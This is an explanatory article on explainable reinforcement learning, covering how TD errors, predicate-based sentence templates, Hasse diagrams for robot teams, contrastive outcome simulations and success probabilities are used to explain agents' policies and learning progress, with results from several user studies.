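# How Reinforcement-Learning Agents Explain Their Policies and Learning Progress in Words

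## Reinforcement learning and what a user may want explained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right move. The agent acts, its environment returns a number (the reward), and over many attempts the agent comes to favour actions that bring more reward in total. Training usually produces a table of numbers or a neural network, and a user can learn very little from reading either. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to fix this. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field. Many of the methods produce pictures or decision trees. In others, the agent or a program attached to it describes in words what the agent does, why, and how far its learning has progressed.

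### A robot in a corridor

A corridor has three cells, A, B and C, from left to right, with a charger just past C. A robot starts in A and can move one cell left or right. The cell it stands in is the state, and each move is an action. Reaching the charger earns a reward of +1. Every other step earns −0.001, a small penalty to discourage delay. A run from A to the charger is an episode, and the charger is a terminal state because the episode ends there. The layout adapts a one-dimensional grid world that Murphy (2024) uses for teaching in *Reinforcement Learning*. The rewards come from *Unveiling the Learning Curve* by Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues, in which a robot learned to move two cubes into place and commented aloud on its progress.

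A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action. "Always move right" is the best policy in this corridor.

To find a good policy, the agent needs to estimate how much reward lies ahead. The usual measure is the return, the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a reward one step further off counts for 0.9 of its full value, and a reward two steps further off for 0.81. Discounting makes short routes worth more than long ones. In Murphy's corridor, where ordinary steps carry no penalty, a discount factor of 1 makes left and right look equally good, since the agent can always turn round and reach the goal eventually. With a factor of 0, the agent considers only the next reward.

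The value of a state, V, is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. A Q-value is the expected return from taking one particular action in a state and following the policy after that. An agent with a finished table of Q-values can act well by picking the action with the highest Q-value in the row for its current state.

At the start the robot has no such knowledge, and all its values are zero. It corrects them after every step, using the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the gap between what it expected a step to be worth and what the step turned out to be worth:

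TD error = r + 0.9 × V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward for the step. The robot then shifts V(now) by the error times a fraction called the learning rate. The charger always has value 0 because no reward follows it.

On the first step from A to B, the error is −0.001 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −0.001. On the first arrival at the charger, it is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, meaning the outcome is much better than predicted. Once V(C) has risen to 1, the error on arrival is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0. If the robot moves right every time and the learning rate is 1, so each update corrects the full error, four episodes run as follows.

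| Episode | TD error, A to B | TD error, B to C | TD error, C to charger | V(A), V(B), V(C) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 1 | −0.001, −0.001, 1 |
| 2 | −0.0009 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.0019, 0.899, 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.8081, 0.899, 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8081, 0.899, 1 |

The effect of the charger spreads backwards one cell per episode. By the fourth episode nothing changes any more. This is convergence, the point in training after which the learned values or policy no longer change materially.

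Real agents must choose their own moves while they learn, which makes convergence harder to reach. After the first episode, an agent with a Q-table would have −0.001 for "right" in A and still 0 for the untried "left". If it always picked the action with the higher value, it would go left, away from the charger it had just found. Designers therefore make the agent explore, typically by having it take a random action some of the time. Murphy states that Q-learning, a standard method that builds such a table, is guaranteed to converge if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. The guarantee no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table, and TD learning can even diverge.

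### Three questions a user may ask

A user watching the robot may ask why it went right just now. The answer would be a local explanation, which covers one action in one state. The same user may want to know how the robot behaves in general, which calls for a policy summary, a description of its behaviour across many states. The user may also ask about the robot's learning status, meaning what it has and has not mastered.

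Saulières sorts the literature by whether each method explains the policy, one sequence of interactions, or one action. The scheme has no separate category for learning status. Much of the work on learning status comes from robotics, where people have to deal with partly trained machines.

After convergence the corridor robot has the following Q-values. (A move left from A runs into the wall and leaves the robot where it was.)

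| State | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.726 | 0.808 |
| B | 0.726 | 0.899 |
| C | 0.808 | 1 |

The agent went right in B because 0.899 is more than 0.726. That explanation is correct but almost useless. The figure 0.899 is the charger's reward, discounted once, minus one step cost, but the table holds only the total and contains nothing about a charger. Many other tasks could produce the same total.

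Sakai and Nagai (2021) argue more broadly in *Explainable Autonomous Robots* that making a policy transparent reveals which action the system takes in each state, but that the only reason the agent can then give is that the action should maximise cumulative reward. A trained agent could give that reason for nearly everything it does, so it does not help anyone tell one action from another.

Their example is a household robot that a user has sent for a cold fizzy drink, but that heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. If the user asks "Why?", a Q-value provides neither of the explanations they may want. They may mean "how come?", in which case the answer is that the user's brother drank the cold one this morning, or "what for?", in which case the answer is what the robot is trying to achieve.

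The corridor table answers the question about general behaviour fairly well, since anyone can check its three rows and see that "right" scores highest in each. Tables become harder to read as the number of states grows. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) simulated a cleaning robot on an eight-by-eight floor with two patches of dirt. Each state combines the robot's position with a record of which patches are clean, giving 256 states. Each extra patch doubles the number, so ten patches would give 65,536. A neural network has no rows to check, and each of its weights can affect the agent's behaviour in many states at once.

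Learning status is the hardest thing to explain from a table, because the table records only the current estimates. A zero may mean that an action is worthless or that the agent has never tried it. A value of 0.41 looks the same whether it is final or still rising. Telling these cases apart requires a history of visits and corrections, which the basic algorithm doesn't keep.

### Why watching the agent is not enough

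An agent's behaviour can look settled while its value estimates are still changing. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as converged, for the purposes of its experiments, after five successful episodes in a row. That is a sensible rule for behaviour, but it doesn't measure the value estimates. If the corridor robot has a learning rate of 0.1 and happens to walk straight to the charger five times running, the value of C has reached only 0.41 on its way to 1, and the sixth arrival still produces a TD error of 0.59.

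People also attribute goals to an agent that it does not have. When Hilpert and colleagues first interviewed nine observers, some thought the agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its rewards did not encode safety. In the main study, 34 people watched clips of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and gave a total of 816 written answers about the robots' goals, knowledge, decisions and learning.

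In the 2026 paper, Hilpert and colleagues went back to those answers and found that observers tend to equate visible success with learning. They mistook exploration for aimlessness, and one wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all". The researchers then tracked the average size of recent TD errors in their simulated cleaner. It peaked sharply within the first 2,400 steps, before the rate of reward visibly rose. From about step 2,500, after reward had levelled off, the errors continued to rise and fall, with smaller and smaller peaks. An observer who judges by success alone will therefore probably underestimate the agent's learning early on and conclude too soon that it has finished.

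This evidence comes from one small grid world with a table of values, and no teacher in the study saw the signal. The TD error is also an unreliable measure of progress. In Murphy's corridor, where ordinary steps earn zero reward and all values start at zero, the error is zero on every step of the first episode until the robot reaches the goal. On those steps, a beginner gives the same reading as a fully trained agent. In the cleaning simulation, errors stayed high at the vases that the robot had learned not to break. It hit them too rarely for its estimates to settle, so a large error at a vase reflected how rarely the robot hit it more than ongoing learning.

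### Who asks, and what for

Some of the people with these questions are teammates, who work alongside the agent and need to fit their actions to what it does next. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a teammate must first gauge how well the robot has mastered the task. Teammates may also have little time for explanations. Sakai and Nagai mention disaster response, where a team of humans and robots may have none, and where a robot might do better to choose a plan that people can predict without an explanation.

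Teachers give the robot demonstrations, corrections or rewards, and they use its explanations to decide what to teach next and when to stop. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a gap between what the robot has learned and what the teacher thinks it has learned. Someone who has shown a robot arm how to insert one chair leg does not know whether it can now insert the others or will break them. The teacher acts on a mental model, a working idea of how the agent behaves and why, and a wrong model can harm the robot's learning. For example, a teacher who believes the robot isn't learning may tell it to try something else just when its values are improving. Largely to prevent such misunderstandings, Matarese and Sciutti (2020), in *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*,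 built a robot that showed its teacher emotional responses derived entirely from the temporal-difference (TD) error.

Operators run a system that others have trained. They have to decide whether to let it continue, take over or switch it off, so the limits of its competence matter more to them than how it learned. Domain experts, such as doctors or engineers, know the task but not the algorithm, and they can use an explanation to check the agent's reasons against what is known in their field. A Q-table does not help either group. Sakai and Nagai argue that much of what explainable AI produces is for people who debug models, and may mean nothing to anyone else. They think more detail would not solve this, because a robot that explained everything it did would overwhelm its user.

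### Where the words come from, and whether they are true

Some explanations come from a separate program. It may read the agent's table and fill in a sentence, or treat the agent as a black box and work from its observed behaviour. It may also train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy, and describe that instead. Other explanations come from the agent itself, either because its policy has a readable form, such as a set of rules, or because it produces words as part of its operation. A listener often cannot tell which kind they are hearing, because a separate program can begin its sentences with "I" too.

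The source of an explanation matters because it affects how far the words can differ from the behaviour. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that researchers often confuse: faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the behaviour, and plausibility, the degree to which it sounds right to a listener.

Suppose the corridor robot says, "I moved right because my battery was low." This is plausible, since the robot was heading for a charger, but it is false. The robot's state consists only of its cell, so a full battery would have made no difference. Such an explanation could arise without any intent to deceive. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which an extra component learns to write explanations from human-written examples. People who watch a robot roll towards a charger will naturally write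 about batteries, and the component will learn to do the same, but nothing in that training ties its sentences to the agent's values. Conversely, "right scores 0.899 and left scores 0.726" is faithful but will persuade hardly anyone.

An agent's own explanation is not automatically safer to rely on. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as any other claim. They also rule out testing an explanation by asking people whether it seems faithful, because people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

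Explanations can also improve users' performance without being faithful to how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a language system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflect how the system reached its answer. Tests of whether users understand a policy can therefore show that an explanation is useful without showing that it is faithful.

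They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) found no agreed metric for the faithfulness of language models' explanations, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. The corridor robot is an easy case, since anyone can list its inputs and see that the battery is not among them. A robot that learns from camera images might well have learned to respond to a battery light, so a list of its inputs would not be enough to dismiss the sentence.

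## Answering questions about a policy with sentence templates

A program can describe a policy without knowing how the agent learned it, as long as it can find out what the agent does in each state. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, used this approach to build a system that lets people question a robot they work with. They demonstrated it on hand-written rules, tables produced by reinforcement learning, and neural networks. They wanted non-experts to be able to use it to find faults.

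The system builds its answers from predicates. Each predicate pairs a yes-or-no test that the system can run on any state, such as "is the charge under 20%?", with a fixed phrase to use when the answer is yes, such as "my battery is low".

### From a question to a sentence

Suppose a delivery robot has three predicates: battery low (B), parcel held (P) and door open (D). A user asks, "When do you charge?" The program matches this to the template "When do you...?" and takes "charge" as the action to look up. It also has templates for "Why didn't you...?" and "What do you do when...?" The program can't answer questions that don't fit a template, although some later systems use a language model to interpret freer wording.

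The program then finds the states in which the robot charges. Three predicates give eight combinations. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| B | P | D | Does the robot charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The program looks for the shortest formula that is true in the five charging rows and false in the other three, because reading out all five rows, though accurate, would give the listener fifteen conditions to take in. Finding such a formula is called Boolean minimisation, and Hayes and Shah use the Quine-McCluskey algorithm for it.

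The algorithm first merges charging rows that differ in only one place. The robot charges in both 100 and 101, so the door makes no difference there, and the two rows merge into 10–, where the dash means "either". The first round of merging gives:

- 000 and 100 become –00
- 100 and 101 become 10–
- 100 and 110 become 1–0
- 101 and 111 become 1–1
- 110 and 111 become 11–

The algorithm then merges the resulting patterns 10– and 11– into 1––. Merging 1–0 and 1–1 also gives 1––. The pattern –00 can't be merged with any other, so the algorithm stops with two patterns, 1–– and –00.

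It remains to choose the smallest set of patterns that covers every charging row. Row 000 fits only –00, and row 111 fits only 1––, so the formula needs both. The pattern 1–– means B, and –00 means neither P nor D. The result is "B, or neither P nor D", and the program puts the predicates' phrases into the template:

"I charge when my battery is low, or when I am not holding a parcel and the door is closed."

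Three conditions now replace fifteen with no loss of accuracy. A user also learns that the robot tops up its battery when it has nothing to carry and the door is shut, which watching a few low-battery trips to the charger would not reveal. The sentence doesn't explain why charging is worthwhile in those states. To explain that, the program would need the robot's estimate of what it gains by charging.

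*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) adapts the method for teams of robots. To answer "Why didn't you...?", the adapted method looks for a short description that fits the state the user is asking about but no state in which the robot does perform the action. Suppose the delivery robot didn't charge in state 001, with a good battery, no parcel and the door open. The shortest such description is 0–1, so the answer is "I didn't charge because my battery is not low and the door is open." The answer leaves out the parcel because it isn't needed to distinguish this state from those in which the robot charges.

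The short answer can mislead if the user treats it as advice. In state 011 the robot has a good battery, a parcel and an open door. The descriptions "battery not low and door open" and "battery not low and parcel held" are equally short. If the program picks the one about the door, the user may close the door and expect the robot to charge, but it won't, because it is still holding the parcel.

For the question "What do you do when...?", the user instead supplies the condition, and the program collects the matching states and lists the robot's actions in them. This requires no minimisation, so it takes much less computation. The version by Boggess and colleagues reports only the most frequent relevant action. They found that the full list could be as unhelpful as "rescue the victim, move, or wait".

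### How the predicates limit the answer

Someone has to write the predicates, and a new task usually needs new ones. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) give part of this job to users. For Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, people interacted with or watched the agent and then named the concepts they thought mattered. A program can learn to recognise each concept from examples of states where it holds and states where it doesn't. Users then get answers in their own vocabulary, but somebody still has to think of every concept and label the examples.

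Adding many predicates also causes a problem, because minimisation can then take much longer. In the worst case the work grows roughly as 3ⁿ/ln n, where n is the number of predicates, so going from 10 predicates to 20 multiplies it by about 45,000. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021) give a running time of 60 to 120 seconds for Hayes and Shah's method with 10 predicates in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*. The time also depends on the program and on how many states the agent visits. Boggess and colleagues answered one question involving 18 yes-or-no variables in 72 milliseconds, but that policy reached only 63 states.

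Tabrez and colleagues developed a faster method that can choose among nearly 10,000 predicates and combinations of predicates in under 50 seconds. It computes in advance where each predicate is true, and it accepts approximate descriptions. In their example, a robot guides someone out of a burning building. Only parts of the central hallway are on fire, and no combination of the available predicates describes exactly those parts, so Quine-McCluskey would find no answer. Their method produces "The center hallway is on fire", which overstates the danger but sends the person down a safe route.

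This works because the aim is to change what the listener does. But for a user who wants to know how a robot behaves, an overstated description of its policy is wrong. Shortening "B, or neither P nor D" to "B, or no parcel" would remove a condition, but the answer would be false whenever the robot has a good battery, no parcel and an open door.

A missing predicate can cause the same error unintentionally. Without a predicate for the door, the program cannot distinguish states 000 and 001, although the robot charges in only one of them. If the program counts a combination of predicate values as "charging" when the robot sometimes charges in it, the answer becomes "I charge when my battery is low or when I am not holding a parcel." If it counts only combinations in which the robot always charges, the answer becomes "I charge when my battery is low." Both answers are wrong, although they read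 fluently and express no uncertainty.

*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) treats incomplete vocabularies as normal, and warns that a system may build an explanation from the concepts it has when it needs a new concept. In the delivery example, the program could detect a problem because the same predicate values occur with different actions. It could not determine whether a missing concept was the cause, because a policy that chooses at random between two actions would produce the same pattern.

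Sreedharan and colleagues' method explains why an alternative plan would fail, for instance why a character in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* cannot simply walk left past a skull. The program lists every concept that is absent in the state where the action failed, since any of them might be a missing requirement. It then samples states in which the action works and removes each concept that is absent there too. In the skull example, "skull not on left" remains and becomes the explanation. If no concepts remain, the program warns that its vocabulary is incomplete. This check can miss a gap in the vocabulary, because an irrelevant concept stays on the list if it happens to hold in every sampled state where the action works. The method therefore also estimates its confidence in an explanation and can withhold the explanation if that confidence is below a threshold.

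### Teams of robots

The number of variables grows with the number of robots. In an example from Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), a drone and two ground vehicles are on a search-and-rescue mission. Rescuing a victim takes the drone and one ground vehicle, removing an obstacle takes both ground vehicles, and any one of the robots can put out a fire. For each robot, six predicates record whether it has detected or completed each task, which gives 18 variables for the three robots.

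A direct adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method gave poor answers here. For the question of when the drone rescues the victim, it produced a sentence saying that the drone detects the victim while a ground vehicle fails to detect the fire or the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle are irrelevant, and the sentence doesn't mention that the drone needs a partner.

Boggess and colleagues added filters that keep only the robots, predicates and joint actions relevant to the question. In the rescue task, this leaves two predicates for each of three robots, or 6 variables. A typical answer has the form "robot III rescues the victim when robots III and I both detect it, or when robots III and II both detect it". With four or five rescue robots, the unfiltered method failed to answer "when" and "why not" questions within an hour, while the filtered method took less than a tenth of a second. The filtered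 method took about four seconds for a warehouse with 19 robots.

The filters rely on the designers' knowledge of the task, including which jobs need two robots. Some of what a user learns about cooperation from these sentences is therefore knowledge the designers put in by hand.

To test the answers, the researchers gave 116 people an explanation and a map and asked what the robots would do. Each person answered six questions with filtered explanations and six with unfiltered ones, averaging 5.2 correct with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. The same people answered questions about a chart of the most probable order of tasks and about an animation of the same sequence. They averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 2 with the chart and 0.9 with the animation, but their ratings of the two did not differ significantly on most measures.

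None of this handles questions about the order of several tasks. A user might ask, for instance, why two of the robots don't clear the obstacle first and then leave one of them to put out the fire alone. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) describe a program that translates such a question into a logical formula and searches a model of the policy for a run that matches. If it finds none, it samples more of the robots' behaviour in case the model missed something. If there is still no match, it finds the first step that fails, explains the failure using the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, corrects that step in the user's plan and checks again. The user gets a reason for every failure, for example that the robots fight the fire before removing the obstacle and that robot I needs robot III's help with the victim.

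In a study with 88 people, participants correctly judged an average of 3.1 out of 4 new plans with these explanations and 0.6 with an adapted single-robot method. However, the single-robot method explained only the first failure in a plan, and half of the plans contained more than one. Participants sometimes lacked a fact they needed to answer.

### Robots that each follow their own policy

All the work on teams described so far assumed a central policy that takes in the state of every robot. In many real teams, each robot has its own policy, sees only what is nearby and shares no clock with the others. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) addresses such teams. They are difficult to explain because each robot's record gives the order of its own tasks but often does not show whether another robot's task came earlier or later.

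Their solution is a Hasse diagram, a drawing of items in which arrows run from earlier to later and items with no path between them have no known order. Suppose four robots leave these records:

| Robot | Tasks, in the order the robot completed them |
|---|---|
| 1 | B |
| 2 | A, C, E |
| 3 | A, E |
| 4 | C, D |

The letters now stand for tasks. The algorithm goes through one robot at a time. It creates a node for each new task, or adds the robot to the existing node if another robot has already recorded that task. It then draws an arrow to that node from the robot's previous task, or from a common starting point if this was its first. The method assumes that robots finish a shared task at the same moment, so shared tasks connect the separate records.

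Finally, the algorithm removes redundant arrows. Robot 3's record gives an arrow from A to E, but the diagram already has a path from A through C to E, so the algorithm removes the direct arrow. It removes the arrow from the start to C for the same reason. The finished diagram has a path from the start to A and on to C, where it branches to D and E, and a separate arrow from the start to B. Boggess and colleagues prove that a diagram built this way never contradicts the order of any robot's tasks and always contains each robot's full list of tasks.

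The program uses these diagrams to decide between "must" and "may". To answer "When do robots 2 and 4 complete task C?", it starts at C and follows the arrows in both directions. It can reach A, D and E, so their order relative to C is known. B is unreachable and might have come before or after C, so the program marks it as uncertain. It repeats this over many simulated episodes, treats the uncertain tasks as completed to avoid missing a requirement, and runs the Quine-McCluskey algorithm. The answer states certain conditions with "must" and uncertain ones with "may". In this example, it would say that robots 2 and 4 must both take part, that task A must be complete and that task B may need to be.

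Similarly, if a user asks "What happens after C?", the program answers that D and E will follow and B may. If the user asks why the two robots don't complete C when only A is done, it answers that B may need to be completed.

"Must" is a stronger word than the evidence supports. An arrow from A to C records that a robot finished A and then C. If robot 2 always does A first, the answer will still be that A must be complete, even if C is possible without it. An operator therefore can't tell from this answer whether the robots could skip A.

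### How far the method scales

The researchers tested the method with up to 19 tasks and up to 9 robots, though not both at once. The table gives the number of conditions in the answer to a "when" question in the largest version of each environment. The comparison method applies Hayes and Shah's approach to each robot separately and pools the answers.

| Environment | Robots | Tasks | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions | Conditions with the comparison method |
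|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Foraging for food | 9 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Doors with pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

Every answer took less than a second, but length was a problem. In the warehouse, the robots' timing was so loosely linked that the program marked every condition in this answer as uncertain. It listed none that must be required and 153 that may be, which is far too many for anyone to use. Even 24 conditions, as in the foraging task, are a lot for one sentence.

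The diagrams are much smaller than the graphs made by a comparison method. In search and rescue, the diagrams have 8 nodes and the graphs have 534. But each diagram covers a single episode, while the graphs cover all 100. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing users the most frequent diagram as a forecast of what the robots will do. In search and rescue with nine robots, however, each of the 100 episodes produced a different diagram, so none was most frequent.

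### The two user studies

The first study tested the summaries on 20 people with an average age of about 23. The researchers replaced each Hasse diagram with a table of which robots did which tasks and a written list of ordering rules, and they showed the three most frequent plans with their likelihoods. The alternative format was a set of side-by-side graphs, one per robot. Each person answered six questions with each format, about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another.

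Participants averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with the graphs. They learned their scores before rating the two formats, yet rated the summaries higher only for completeness. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have found the flowchart style of the graphs familiar. The graphs can mislead because each one highlights the most likely sequence for a single robot, and those sequences together may not form the most likely plan for the team.

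The second study tested the sentences on 21 people, in a rescue scenario with four robots and four tasks. Each person answered two questions of each type ("when", "why not" and "what") with each method. They did significantly better with the "must" and "may" sentences on all three types. The effect sizes ranged from 2.16 to 2.96, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Participants also rated these sentences higher on all seven measures, including understanding and trust, and took no longer to answer.

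Some of that advantage comes from the questions. Sample screens in the preprint by Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), which has the same title, include a question that required participants to select every task that "could occur" after a robot checked the stairs. The new explanation listed two tasks that would follow and one that might. The comparison method has no category for tasks that might follow, so its readers could not have known about the third. The study therefore shows that people can read and apply "may" correctly when an explanation contains a handful of conditions, but it did not test them on anything like the 24 conditions of the foraging task.

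## Explaining an action by its expected outcome

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) objected that Hayes and Shah's method lists the conditions for an action but gives no motive for it. They proposed explaining an action by what it leads to instead.

People who ask "why?" usually have another option in mind, so the program compares the course of action the agent took (the fact) with the one the user expected (the foil). An answer that states how the two differ is called a contrastive explanation.

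### Simulating the user's alternative

In van der Waa and colleagues' example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right. Forest slows it down and carries a small penalty. Traps end the episode, and so does a monster that approaches once the agent enters its area. The agent observes its coordinates and what lies in the adjacent squares. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up.

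The program first needs words for states and outcomes. As in Hayes and Shah's system, classifiers translate each state into conditions such as "next to the forest". A second translation turns actions into outcomes such as "in a trap" or "at the goal", and the designer marks each outcome as good or bad.

Next, the program turns the user's suggestion into a policy that it can run. It adds a bonus to the agent's own Q-values:

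Q_foil(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_user(s, a)

The bonus, Q_user, is meant to be just large enough for the suggested action to outscore the learned one. It fades with the distance d from the current state, in proportion to exp(−(d/σ)²), where the designer chooses σ. At a distance of σ the bonus has 37% of its full weight, and at 3σ about 0.01%. The simulated agent therefore follows the user's suggestion for a while and then returns to its learned policy. It can still depart from the suggestion where another action has a much higher expected reward, so the simulation shows how this agent would behave if it tried the suggested moves. Forcing those moves would be easier but would not show this.

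Finally, the program simulates both policies for a set number of steps in a model of the environment, which it may have to learn separately. It follows the most likely result of each move, translates both paths into outcomes and removes the outcomes they share. If the agent's route leads through the forest to the goal and the user's route ends next to the monster, listing only the outcomes unique to the agent's route gives "I will pass through the forest, but I will reach the goal." This explanation omits the monster, which is the reason for the detour. To include it, the program has to list the outcomes unique to either route, an option that van der Waa and colleagues also describe.

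They showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for this grid and asked which one in each pair better helped them understand the agent. The participants then said which properties had guided their choices. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's strategy over explanations of a single action, and detailed explanations over sparse ones. The preference for strategy may be due to the grid, where the best next move was usually obvious and hardly needed explaining. The survey measured only preference and did not test whether participants understood the agent.

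### Replacing the Q-value with a probability of success

*Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) summarizes an action's consequences as the probability that the robot will complete its task after taking it, which a list of outcomes doesn't include. A robot could say that going left gives it "a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal" instead of reporting that "left" has a Q-value of −0.181. The paper presents three ways to obtain this probability.

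The first uses memory. The robot records every action it takes and, at the end of each episode, whether it succeeded:

P(s, a) = uses of a in s during successful episodes ÷ all uses of a in s

This needs a lot of memory, and more with every episode. Cruz and colleagues treat the result as the most accurate of the three because it comes directly from experience. But the count gives old attempts the same weight as recent ones. If an action failed on its first 40 uses, while the robot was still learning, and succeeded on the next 60, the robot will report 60% even if the action now works every time.

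The second method learns the probability alongside the Q-values, in a table of the same size:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α × [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and φ is 1 if the step completes the task and 0 otherwise. The bracketed expression is a TD error with φ in place of the reward and no discounting. Old failures gradually lose their influence. In larger tasks, a second neural network can replace the table.

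The third method needs no extra memory, because it calculates the figure from the Q-value. It assumes that the only reward, R, comes at the end. A Q-value is then roughly R multiplied by the discount factor γ once for each step still to go, so the number of steps is

n ≈ log_γ(Q ÷ R)

Cruz and colleagues rescale this distance into a percentage:

P ≈ (1 − σ) × (½ × log₁₀(Q ÷ R) + 1)

In this formula, σ is the share of moves that go astray, and the program limits results to between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the logarithm and the ½ so that the curve would resemble those of the other two methods. No step in the derivation converts a distance into a chance of success. The corridor robot from the introduction always reaches its charger, and its Q-values for "right" are 0.808, 0.899 and 1 in cells A, B and C. But the formula gives it a 95% chance of success from A, 98% from B and 100% from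 C.

The researchers compared the methods in a simulation in which a robot crosses a set of rooms to reach a table. Some doors lead out of the building and end the episode in failure. With 10% of moves going astray, the three methods gave these averages for one room after 300 episodes:

| Method | Move right, towards the table | Move left, out of the building |
|---|---|---|
| Counted from memory | 86.9% | 4.8% |
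| Learned alongside the Q-values | 93.8% | 14.6% |
| Calculated from the Q-value | 85.9% | 22.7% |

The calculated figure is within a point of the count from memory for the good move, but almost five times as high as the count for the bad one. A user would still learn which move is better, but might think the bad one is merely risky even though it nearly always fails.

Cruz and colleagues also applied the formula to a robot arm that sorts six objects using camera images. The arm could report a 59% chance of sorting them all if it grabbed an object and a 38% chance if it moved left. It earns a reward of 0.4 for each of the first five objects, so the assumption of a single reward at the end does not hold. The researchers could not feasibly count successes from memory with camera images, so they had no record to compare with the 59%.

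### A route that pays more but works less often

Suppose a robot can reach its charger in two steps by a route that works 80% of the time, or in five steps by a route that works 98% of the time. It earns +1 on arrival and nothing if it fails, and its discount factor is 0.9. The two routes are worth:

- Short route: 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72
- Long route: 0.98 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.64

The agent takes the short route because discounting makes an earlier reward worth more, even though the long route is 18 percentage points more likely to work. If it said "I chose it because it is more likely to work", it would be wrong. With a discount factor above about 0.935, it would switch to the long route, although neither route's chance of success would have changed.

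The three methods behave very differently here. With enough experience of both routes, the first two give the true figures:

| Method | Short route (chosen) | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Counted from memory, or learned | 80% | 98% |
| Calculated from the Q-value, with σ = 0 | 93% | 90% |

The usual sentence sounds odd with the true figures: "I took the short route because it has an 80% chance of success, compared with 98% for the long one." A user would notice that something was missing and could ask about it. With the calculated figures, the sentence sounds reasonable but is false. This will happen in every such conflict. The formula gives a higher percentage to the action with the higher Q-value, so the explanation cannot show that the agent passed over a safer option.

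Simulating both routes would not necessarily help. The most likely path along each route ends at the charger, and van der Waa and colleagues' method would remove this shared outcome from the answer. They mention that a program could keep a full set of possible paths with their probabilities, which would preserve the difference in how often the routes fail. A correct explanation also has to mention time, such as "The short route fails more often, but it is quicker, and I give more weight to early rewards." An operator whose robot carries something fragile could then ask for a different discount factor or a penalty for failure.

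The conflict could not easily appear in Cruz and colleagues' room simulation, because the two paths from the starting room are symmetric and, in the room from the earlier table, the safer move is also the quicker one.

### The trial with non-experts

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, recruited 228 members of the public online to rate these sentences. They dropped roughly the fastest fifth, who had finished in under five minutes, leaving 183. Each person saw eight robot actions in four settings: a grid-world island, the rooms, the sorting arm, and a real humanoid robot repeating the room task. After each action, the robot explained it with either a Q-value or a probability, chosen at random, and the participant rated the explanation from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful).

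| Group, by self-rated knowledge of machine learning | People | Q-value | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts (0 to 2 out of 10) | 84 | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| Experts (8 to 10 out of 10) | 22 | 7.33 | 8.36 |

Non-experts also rated probabilities a little higher when the robot compared two actions (7.88) than when it gave a figure for one (7.25), while experts tended to do the opposite. The published significance tests compare each set of ratings with the midpoint of the scale and don't compare the two kinds of explanation with each other, but the gap between the two kinds is so wide for non-experts that the missing test hardly matters.

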